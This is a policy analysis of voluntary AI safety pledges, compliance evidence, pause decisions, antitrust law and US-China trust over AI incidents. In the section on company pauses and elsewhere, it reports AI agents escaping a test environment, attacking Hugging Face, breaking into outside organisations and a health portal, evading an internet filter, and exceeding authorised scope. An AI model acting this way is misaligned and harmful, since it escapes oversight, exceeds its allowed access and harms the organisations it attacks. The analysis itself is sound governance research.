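In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have specialists attack their models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, protect unreleased weights and report publicly on what their models can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, notes that the July version covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a lab slightly behind the leader had promised nothing about its next model. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

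At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments obtained commitments from 16 companies. Each company promised to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company chose its own thresholds, and setting them high would make the promise easier to keep. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) notes that the organisers approached several Chinese companies, but only Zhipu signed.

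In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, led the effort. Some of the wording is identical to the Seoul text, and the companies likewise promised red-teaming and openness about their models' limits. They also made more detailed promises about data security and a specific one about open-source projects. Unlike the Seoul text, the Chinese text does not focus on red lines. Singer suggests that Beijing did not want to appear to be over-regulating the industry again after its technology crackdown.

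The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 carries the signatures of President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep it from hacking other systems.
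2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure problems are fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so six auditors could each approve a different standard. It also sets no limit on compute and no level of risk at which a company must stop, so a company could set up all four layers and still train a larger model than any before it.

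The companies have since accepted some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Each company will only "aim" to have its board committee meet by the January date.

| Pledge | Who signed | What an outsider could test | What happens on breach |
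|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 companies, mostly American | Whether the company publishes reports on new models and rewards people who find flaws | No penalty and no official monitoring |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, including Zhipu | Whether it published a safety framework on time, with thresholds | No penalty |
| Chinese industry alliance, December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies | Whether it publishes information about its models' risks and limits | No legal penalty, but the ministry behind the alliance also regulates the industry |
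| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 American companies and the president | Whether it has an auditor, an internal team and a board committee | No penalty; problems go to the company's own board |

### Evidence of compliance

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments, such as whether the company had a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched for documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if those documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

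The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. Membership may have helped, but these companies are also among the largest developers and have the most staff to write such documents.

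The 16 companies averaged only 17% on the commitment to secure model weights. Together they earned about eight of a possible 48 points across its three indicators, and all of those points went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A foreign government would care about this commitment in particular, because no agreement would bind whoever stole a model.

These scores measure what companies disclose, so real compliance could be higher. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and some of those that scored zero hardly develop models of their own. The study also cannot show that the pledge changed anyone's behaviour, since a company might have tested its models anyway. But three years after the White House announced the commitments, outsiders, including other governments, still cannot tell from public documents whether the companies kept many of them.

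There is less evidence on Chinese signatories. Zhipu had not published the framework it promised at Seoul when the Paris summit opened in February 2025. That July the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, had a panel of experts grade seven developers on safety. Anthropic received a C+, the highest grade, while Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. The institute cautioned that its criteria reward public disclosure, which is less common among Chinese companies, and that Chinese firms rely less on self-regulation because the state already regulates them. DeepSeek published safety test results for its R1 model in *Nature* that September, which is some evidence that it kept its promise to be open about risks.

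The most detailed Chinese risk framework came from a state-backed institute rather than a large company. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published it in July 2025 with the research group Concordia AI. It defines red lines for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and lower "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. The laboratory tested models from several countries and found that none crossed a red line. The framework shows that Chinese researchers can write the kind of thresholds that the industry alliance left out, but it does not commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to observe them.

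### Why Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause

Anthropic made one of the industry's strongest promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy it first published in 2023, which said the company would pause development of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that promise. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made the change openly, and California's law on safety frameworks allows such revisions.

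A simple calculation with two hypothetical labs, each deciding whether to pause, shows the pressure behind this change. The table gives the first lab's benefit in arbitrary units.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| First lab pauses | 8 | 2 |
| First lab continues | 10 | 5 |

The first lab gains by continuing whatever its rival does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if the rival pauses, and 5 instead of 2 if the rival continues. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and get 5, although each would get 8 if both paused. A pledge does not change these numbers unless a lab loses something by breaking it. If a government fined each lab 4 for continuing, continuing would bring only 6 or 1, and both labs would pause. But if each lab saw only a 50% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be 2, and each would do better by continuing whenever its rival did.

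The calculation changes if the labs believe that the race endangers them too. Suppose a possible accident costs each lab 3 whenever either of them continues. Subtracting 3 from every outcome except the joint pause gives:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| First lab pauses | 8 | −1 |
| First lab continues | 7 | 2 |

Now the first lab prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to continue if its rival continues. With these numbers, pausing is the better choice when the lab is more than 75% sure that its rival will pause. If it had four rivals, any of which could undermine the pause by continuing, and judged each independently, it would need to be about 93% sure of each. In this situation a pledge can work without a fine, provided the other companies can check that it is being kept.

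Anthropic's condition about having a lead fits either table. A lab that is far ahead can pause without being overtaken, while one level with its rivals has to guess what they will do. A pledge with this condition is of little use to another government, though, because the race is usually close and the lab itself judges whether it is ahead.

### The pauses that companies did make

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests, said on 31 August that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier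 training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again after an agent in training got past an internet filter on 20 September. It said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

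These decisions count against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. Both companies gave up training time while their rivals kept working, and no public order required them to. But each pause followed an accident that exposed the company to lawsuits, angry customers and investigation, which gave it reasons to stop whatever its rivals did. Each company also decided what its pause covered and when it ended. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after lifting its August hold. A rival government that wanted a year without larger models would need companies to stop when nothing had gone wrong.

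Many people inside the labs doubt that companies can slow AI development on their own. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors.

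On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each lab, then coordination between companies on their pace, and finally worldwide cooperation between governments. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the evaluators would come from organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and would have continuing access to internal systems, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same that day, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

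Embedded evaluators could provide the assurance required in the second table, because they would see training runs and internal models that never reach the public. They would be less useful to Beijing, which would have to trust an American organisation under contract with an American company. American labs would also still know little about their Chinese competitors, none of which has made the same promise. This is why Amodei's third step depends on governments.

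### Prosecuting a company for a broken promise

American law can give a company's safety pledge some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, so it could bring a case against a lab that falsely told customers it tested every model for dangerous abilities.

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The commission has not announced that either lab deceived anyone. State officials can also bring consumer protection cases. Engadget's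 *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer protection law.

Facebook, for example, settled charges in 2012 that it had misled users by breaking its privacy promises. It paid no fine, but the settlement placed it under a legally binding order. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

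Consumer law protects customers, and a pledge to pause training is not obviously a promise to them. A subscriber who bought Claude to write software would have trouble showing that Anthropic's promise to stop building larger models influenced the purchase. A company can also usually avoid liability by announcing a new policy before it departs from the old one, as Anthropic did in February. The Accord's deadlines would support a stronger case, because it is possible to verify whether a company has hired an outside auditor. But companies may make vaguer promises if they expect to be prosecuted for breaking precise ones.

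### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

Companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking the Sherman Act, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, seeking to represent paying users across the country. They claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. They accept that any company may slow down on its own, and they do not object to companies asking the government for rules or exemptions.

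The evidence described so far looks weak, because saying that the industry should slow down is different from agreeing to do it, and the most concrete promise that day was about evaluators. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. In a recent ruling described in Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), Judge Rita Lin dismissed claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed.

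If the labs signed a pact to limit training, good intentions might not protect them from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition and that an industry could not defend itself by calling competition dangerous. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The labs would be holding back a riskier product rather than a safer one, but their agreement would also limit technical development.

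Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thinks large companies would use both to keep out smaller ones. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the labs didn't need a waiver just to talk about safety. But by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's (2026) *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

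Companies could ask for something less than an antitrust exemption. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that competitors could share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this is a good model for exchanging warnings about dangerous behaviour or flaws in models, but a poor one for agreeing on release dates or training budgets. The department will also review a plan in advance and say by letter whether it intends to sue. But it can withdraw these letters, as it did in August 2026 with one from 1987, a month after relaunching the review programme (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). Nor would a letter stop private plaintiffs from suing. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act would give the labs firmer protection.

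The antitrust problem largely disappears if Congress orders the slowdown, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. American labs therefore need some government help even to restrain themselves jointly. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also forbids competitors from agreeing to limit new technology, but it exempts some agreements that serve the public interest. A Chinese pact drawn up under a ministry's guidance would be unlikely to end up in court.

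### How a pledge looks from the other country

Trump's signature on the Accord does not make it an American commitment to China. A head of state's public statement can bind a country. In 1974, the International Court of Justice held France to its president's announcement that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But that announcement was about France's own conduct, whereas in the Accord the companies promise to control their own models and the United States promises nothing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the firms should police themselves.

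Chinese officials also have reason to ask whether Washington would let a company keep a pledge that became inconvenient. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for keeping its limits on military use. Anthropic did not give way, which shows that an American company can keep a promise against its government's wishes. That independence also means Washington cannot guarantee what other companies will do.

A Chinese pledge is harder to interpret. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the ministry research institute that announced the 2024 commitments, also leads much of the alliance's work. Singer notes that the alliance's recommendations and joint pledge of 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The 2024 commitments could likewise be an early sign of binding law, which would make them more significant than their text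 suggests. Two years later, though, China still has no binding limit on training.

Official backing also makes it harder to tell why a company signed. DeepSeek may have signed because it worries about dangerous models, or because refusing to join an alliance guided by its own regulator would have been unwise. A company that signed out of obedience would probably ignore the pledge just as readily if officials told it to. Foreign officials would learn more from a choice that hurt the company's business, such as withholding a popular model that had failed the company's safety tests.

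## How American and Chinese analysts judge each other's control over AI firms

When an AI company breaks an agreed limit, the other country's government has to decide whether the company acted alone, which will depend heavily on how much control it thinks the company's own government has over its firms. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that officials usually overestimate that control. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), he proposed that they see other states as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are, and he repeated the point in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976).

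One reason Jervis gave is that people squeeze complicated events into a single pattern and are reluctant to admit that an incident does not fit it. Another is that they know little about how other governments make decisions. They see only the final policy, so they construct a rational explanation for it, even though they know such an explanation would not work for their own government. Yuqi's *preception and misperception in IP* (2021), a set of reading notes on the 1976 book, adds that hostile blocs tend to overestimate each other's unity. Jervis noted the same habit in the US House of Representatives, where members of each party tended to think the other was more disciplined.

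One of his examples closely resembles a breach by an AI company. In the late 1880s, Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government overestimated both its own control and its rival's, because it assumed that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy.

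Jervis supported his hypothesis with historical examples but did not measure how often the error occurs. China may also control its companies more tightly than the United States does, even if Americans overestimate the difference. Trying to see things from the other side may not correct the error. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a review of behavioural research, warns that such attempts can amplify a conflict, because American observers tend to project their own outlook and Chinese observers tend to see an adversary.

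### American views of Chinese companies

Many American officials and executives treat Chinese companies as arms of the state. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said in July 2020 that the telecoms company Huawei would have to give the Chinese government any data it asked for. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate its models. That September, Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operated. It reasoned that Chinese law could force them to cooperate with the intelligence services, whatever their staff wanted.

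These arguments are about what Beijing could demand, and the record of Ant, Didi and Manus suggests that a large company would find it very hard to refuse. The arguments give much less evidence that officials direct a lab's everyday decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with Chinese developers and benefit when customers distrust those developers.

Other American scholars describe Chinese companies that bargain with officials and often outpace them. In *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005), Scott Kennedy found that companies regularly lobbied the central government and sometimes changed its policies. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan describes how Tencent promoted the neutral term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfake", and the internet regulator later used Tencent's term in the title of its rules. The regulator finished those rules in November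 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then had to start writing new ones for chatbots. The first draft of the chatbot rules required chatbots' output to be true and accurate. After companies and scholars objected, the final version only required companies to take effective measures to make it more accurate.

A third group thinks Beijing could restrain its labs but does not want to. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said in September 2026 that China had "already rejected" a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He also said of a Chinese promise that "we don't have trust and we can't verify." These objections are separate because an offer from Washington might persuade an unwilling Beijing, but better relations alone would not make a data centre easier to inspect.

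Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, gives a more sympathetic account of China's reluctance in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. She thinks Beijing takes the risks seriously and plans a good deal of regulation, but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel reported by the American broadcaster VOA that China is close enough behind the United States in the AI race to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

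The claim that Beijing can restrain its labs also needs some qualification. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service. But no rule gives an independent evaluator continuing access to a lab while it develops a model. Officials could order such access, and a lab would probably comply, but officials have not yet shown that they can supervise a long training run.

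These disagreements affect what Washington should ask for and offer. If Chinese labs are arms of the state, the party leadership's agreement is nearly enough. If the labs bargain with the state, American negotiators also need to know how officials would supervise companies that have strong reasons to seek exceptions. If Beijing is able to restrain the labs but unwilling to, the negotiators need to offer something that would make restraint in its interest, such as an equal limit on American labs.

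The first view can also do damage. In *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022), Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argue that the party tightened its hold on companies largely to protect its rule at home. Foreign governments saw a threat and responded by restricting Chinese investment and technology. Beijing could take those restrictions as proof that it needed more control.

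### Chinese views of Washington and the labs

Chinese officials often claim that rich companies control the American government. China's foreign ministry argued in *The State of Democracy in the United States* (2021) that money pervades American elections, lawmaking and administration. By that argument, an American promise about AI would last only as long as the labs supported it.

Chinese coverage of the White House Accord gave readers some support for that view. China National Radio's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026) carried a state television report relaying American observations that the pledge had no legal force or penalties. *科技巨頭簽AI安全承諾 違規處罰機制空白* (2026), from Hong Kong's China Review News, mentioned the missing penalties in its headline. It also reported that Trump had compared the Accord to a constitution while saying he did not intend to regulate by law.

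But not all Chinese writers treated the Accord and the announcements around it as a question of who controls whom. Trump issued an order the same day renaming AI "super intelligence", and the scholar Jiang Yuhao responded by writing about the technology's disappointing effect on productivity, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

The Accord also fits a different explanation, that Washington could restrain its labs but prefers not to. *特朗普与美国科技巨头签署AI安全协议* (2026), in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, reported that Trump said on the day of the signing that he did not want to govern AI jointly with Xi Jinping. He thought joint governance would keep American companies from building better products than their Chinese rivals. The Accord's text allows its steps to become law later. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the main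 obstacle was Trump's preferences rather than the labs' power over him.

The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies control Washington. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, publicly supported putting national security first and wrote that some things matter more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation" (quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*). But the US order behind the suspension was aimed at foreigners, so a Chinese observer could also see it as another American attempt to keep advanced technology from other countries. Jervis warned that people treat an event as proof of their theory when it fits a competing theory just as well.

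#### The labs and Washington as one bloc

Chinese state media more often describe the labs and the government as partners. After Dario Amodei proposed in September that labs slow down, China Daily argued in an editorial that efforts to hold China back were moving to software because restrictions on chips had failed. It compared the proposed coordination to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. A Global Times column called the proposal part of a cold-war playbook, according to the Russian outlet The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации* (2026), citing The Washington Post.

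This view has some basis. In his essay, Amodei also called for tighter restrictions on Chinese developers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say that protecting the American lead is a matter of national security. But Trump publicly disagreed with the labs about slowing down, rejecting the idea on 14 September, the day China Daily published its editorial. Chinese commentators interpreted this disagreement as a common plan, which looks like the mistake Jervis described.

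Wu Xinbo, who heads an international studies institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, is suspicious of the US government as well. He told a security forum in Beijing in mid-September that Washington might use AI talks to delay China's progress and that China "must be very careful", according to *陸學者：美欲AI對話 拖延中國發展* (2026) in Taiwan's United Daily News. He saw no sign that the United States was slowing down. Even so, he thought the two countries should consider writing rules together because, by his estimate, they have 90% of the world's AI capability. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told the same forum that the need for cooperation was growing.

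#### Promises that may not outlast a president

Beijing has long complained that American promises do not last. In 2020 its foreign ministry criticised the United States for refusing to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which the Clinton administration had signed, and for leaving the Paris Agreement, which President Obama had joined. The Senate had made clear that it would not accept Kyoto, and Trump left Paris on his own authority, so an American commitment can fail either because Congress rejects it or because a new president reverses it.

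The trade talks of 2018 and 2019 show how easily each side sees the other's reversals as bad faith. In a June 2019 white paper, the Chinese government accused Washington of three reversals. In one, the White House undercut a truce announced in May 2018 by saying ten days later that it would go ahead with tariffs. American negotiators said that China reneged in May 2019 by deleting commitments from a draft agreement. According to some press accounts, the Chinese negotiators had promised legal changes that other leaders would not accept. If so, this was closer to what Putnam called involuntary defection than to a plan to deceive.

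After Republican setbacks in the November 2026 midterm elections, Wu told the state newspaper Global Times that the result had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. He spoke on the day of a summit that both governments wanted to present as a success, and he was commenting on Trump's attitude, not on what the new Congress would do. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought shifting politics in Washington would test the improvement in relations. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the last ten months of a three-year pause agreed at that summit would have depended on his successor.

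### How a rival reads a breach

A simple calculation shows how beliefs about control affect the response to a breach. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival's leaders are cheating by secretly letting their labs break the agreement. If they are cheating, the chance of a visible breach within a year is 80%. If they are not, a company might still break the rules on its own, and the chance of that depends on how well the leaders control their companies.

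Imagine 100 agreements of this kind. In 20 of them the rival is cheating, and 16 of those 20 produce a visible breach. If the 80 faithful governments have nearly full control, only 5% of them have a breach, which makes 4. So 16 of the 20 breaches come from cheats, and a breach raises suspicion from 20% to 80%. If faithful governments have weak control and 40% of them have a breach, that makes 32, and only 16 of the 48 breaches come from cheats. Suspicion then rises to just 33%. In symbols, where *b* is the chance of a breach under a faithful government:

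Suspicion after a breach = (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × *b*)

| | Rival thought to have nearly full control | Rival thought to have weak control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach if the rival is faithful | 5% | 40% |
| Chance of a year without a breach | 80% | 52% |
| Suspicion after a breach | 80% | 33% |
| Suspicion after a year without one | 5% | 8% |

A reputation for control therefore makes a government's promise more valuable when it is made. The other side expects an 80% chance of a year without a breach, compared with 52% when it thinks control is weak, so it should be willing to give more in return. But the same reputation makes accidents much more damaging, because other states are less likely to believe the government when it blames a company.

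This is a harder problem for Beijing than for Washington at present. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. An Australian official could easily believe that Washington was not involved. If a DeepSeek agent had broken into an American health system, many officials in Washington would probably have suspected the Chinese state, especially if they already regarded DeepSeek as state-controlled.

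Things are worse if the reputation is wrong. Suppose China's control over its labs is weak, so that there is a 40% chance of a breach each year even if China keeps its word, but American officials put that chance at 5%. Suppose also that the United States would leave the agreement once its suspicion passed 50%. China would then have a 40% chance of losing the agreement in the first year despite keeping its word. If American officials had judged China's control correctly, one breach would have raised their suspicion only to 33%, and the agreement would have survived. A second breach the next year would have raised it to exactly 50%.

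The calculation assumes that cheating is equally visible in both cases, which is doubtful because a government with strong control over its companies and the press could also hide violations better. If cheating by such a government had only a 20% chance of producing a visible breach, one breach would raise suspicion to 50%, not 80%. But a year without a breach would lower suspicion only from 20% to 17%, because a government that hid its cheating would also show no breach. Secrecy would take away much of the benefit of a reputation for control. Schaefer expects that after a major AI incident Beijing might shut others out rather than share what had happened, as it did with COVID-19. If so, a Chinese government that had kept its commitments would be withholding the evidence that could clear it.

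A government could try to escape the dilemma by reporting a company's breach before the other side discovered it. This would help if faithful governments were more likely than cheats to report. Suppose faithful governments report half of their companies' breaches in advance and cheats report a tenth. For a rival thought to have nearly full control, a reported breach would raise the suspected chance of cheating to 44%, and an unreported one to 88%. Cheats could report harmless breaches to look honest, so reports would need details that the other side could check.

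Jervis also recommended two safeguards for officials interpreting such events. They should write down beforehand what would count for and against their theory, so that they notice when it fails, and they should have people argue for the unpopular explanation, preferably people who believe it. In an AI dispute, an American official might be assigned to build the strongest case that a Chinese lab had deceived Beijing, and a Chinese official might be assigned to argue that an American lab had deceived Washington.

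### What unofficial dialogues have found

Scholars, former officials and company researchers from both countries have met for years in "track two" talks, where they do not formally represent their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing began such talks on AI and national security in 2019 and published a glossary of AI terms in 2024. The Financial Times reported that people from OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023.

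The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading Western and Chinese scientists. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants called on governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of compute or capability. They wanted registration to inform governments about the most advanced AI inside their borders and give them ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. Both groups of scientists thus agreed that governments needed to know more about their own labs and have more power over them.

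In Phoenix Television's *中美经贸磋商新增AI议题* (2026), Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, says that unofficial talks also discussed a system for notifying the other country of AI incidents. He thinks such a system is technically possible if the two governments first define which incidents it covers and who contacts whom. He does not think the time is right for a comprehensive agreement and wants each issue discussed separately and on equal terms.

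These meetings provide little evidence about whether either side trusts the other's control over its companies. Most are private, and participants publish only what they can agree on. Nobody has published a systematic survey of participants' beliefs before and after the meetings. Attendees are also likely to be more interested in cooperation than the officials who would have to approve an agreement. The glossary and the Beijing statement are useful in showing that experts can agree on words and goals, but they reveal little about how a government would respond to a breach.

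Jervis described a similar problem in official diplomacy. In 1918, Allied governments wrongly thought Japan was ready to intervene in Siberia without American consent, partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly to the foreign minister, who was in the minority that favoured doing so. American participants who mainly meet Tsinghua scholars could make the same mistake about Beijing, and Chinese participants who mainly meet safety researchers from the American labs could make it about those labs.

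## The 2026 US-China incident channel as a test case

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The channel requires less of companies than a cap or a pause would. But officials can use it only if they learn of an incident, and for most incidents that depends on a company telling them.

### The Washington texts of September

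US and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold new talks, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026) from CCTV, China's state broadcaster. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that a first AI dialogue had taken place during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. That night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both texts, which match almost word for word. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits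 and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese ministry expected it "in November 2026".

The two governments' accounts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". China's text uses "AI" throughout, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the ministry as saying only that it "respects the US side's wording". The Chinese list also includes a planned memorandum between the two armed forces on crisis communication.

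Neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or names an office to report it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. Strictly speaking, the two governments promised only to open a line, which they could do without ever sending a warning.

The two governments also seem to want different things from the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Three days after the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for AI governance and said the United Nations should have the central role (Yeni Safak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway'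 for global governance*).

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The two leaders met again on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, they agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. In the English version carried by Global Times, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. In Xinhua's Chinese text, Trump named farm products, energy and super intelligence as areas for more cooperation. The official Chinese account does not mention military decisions, guardrails, the dialogue or the incident channel.

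Washington does not appear to have published a text on the meeting, so the American version comes from what Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters. Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He first said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not. Either would go further than the November 2024 understanding, in which President Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

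The wording on guardrails is even less certain. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance is a news aggregator that converts sums of money into yen, so the quotations may have been translated into Japanese and back. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, says that Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails", but he gave no details. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) relayed his remarks about joint safeguards but did not report that Xi had agreed to any.

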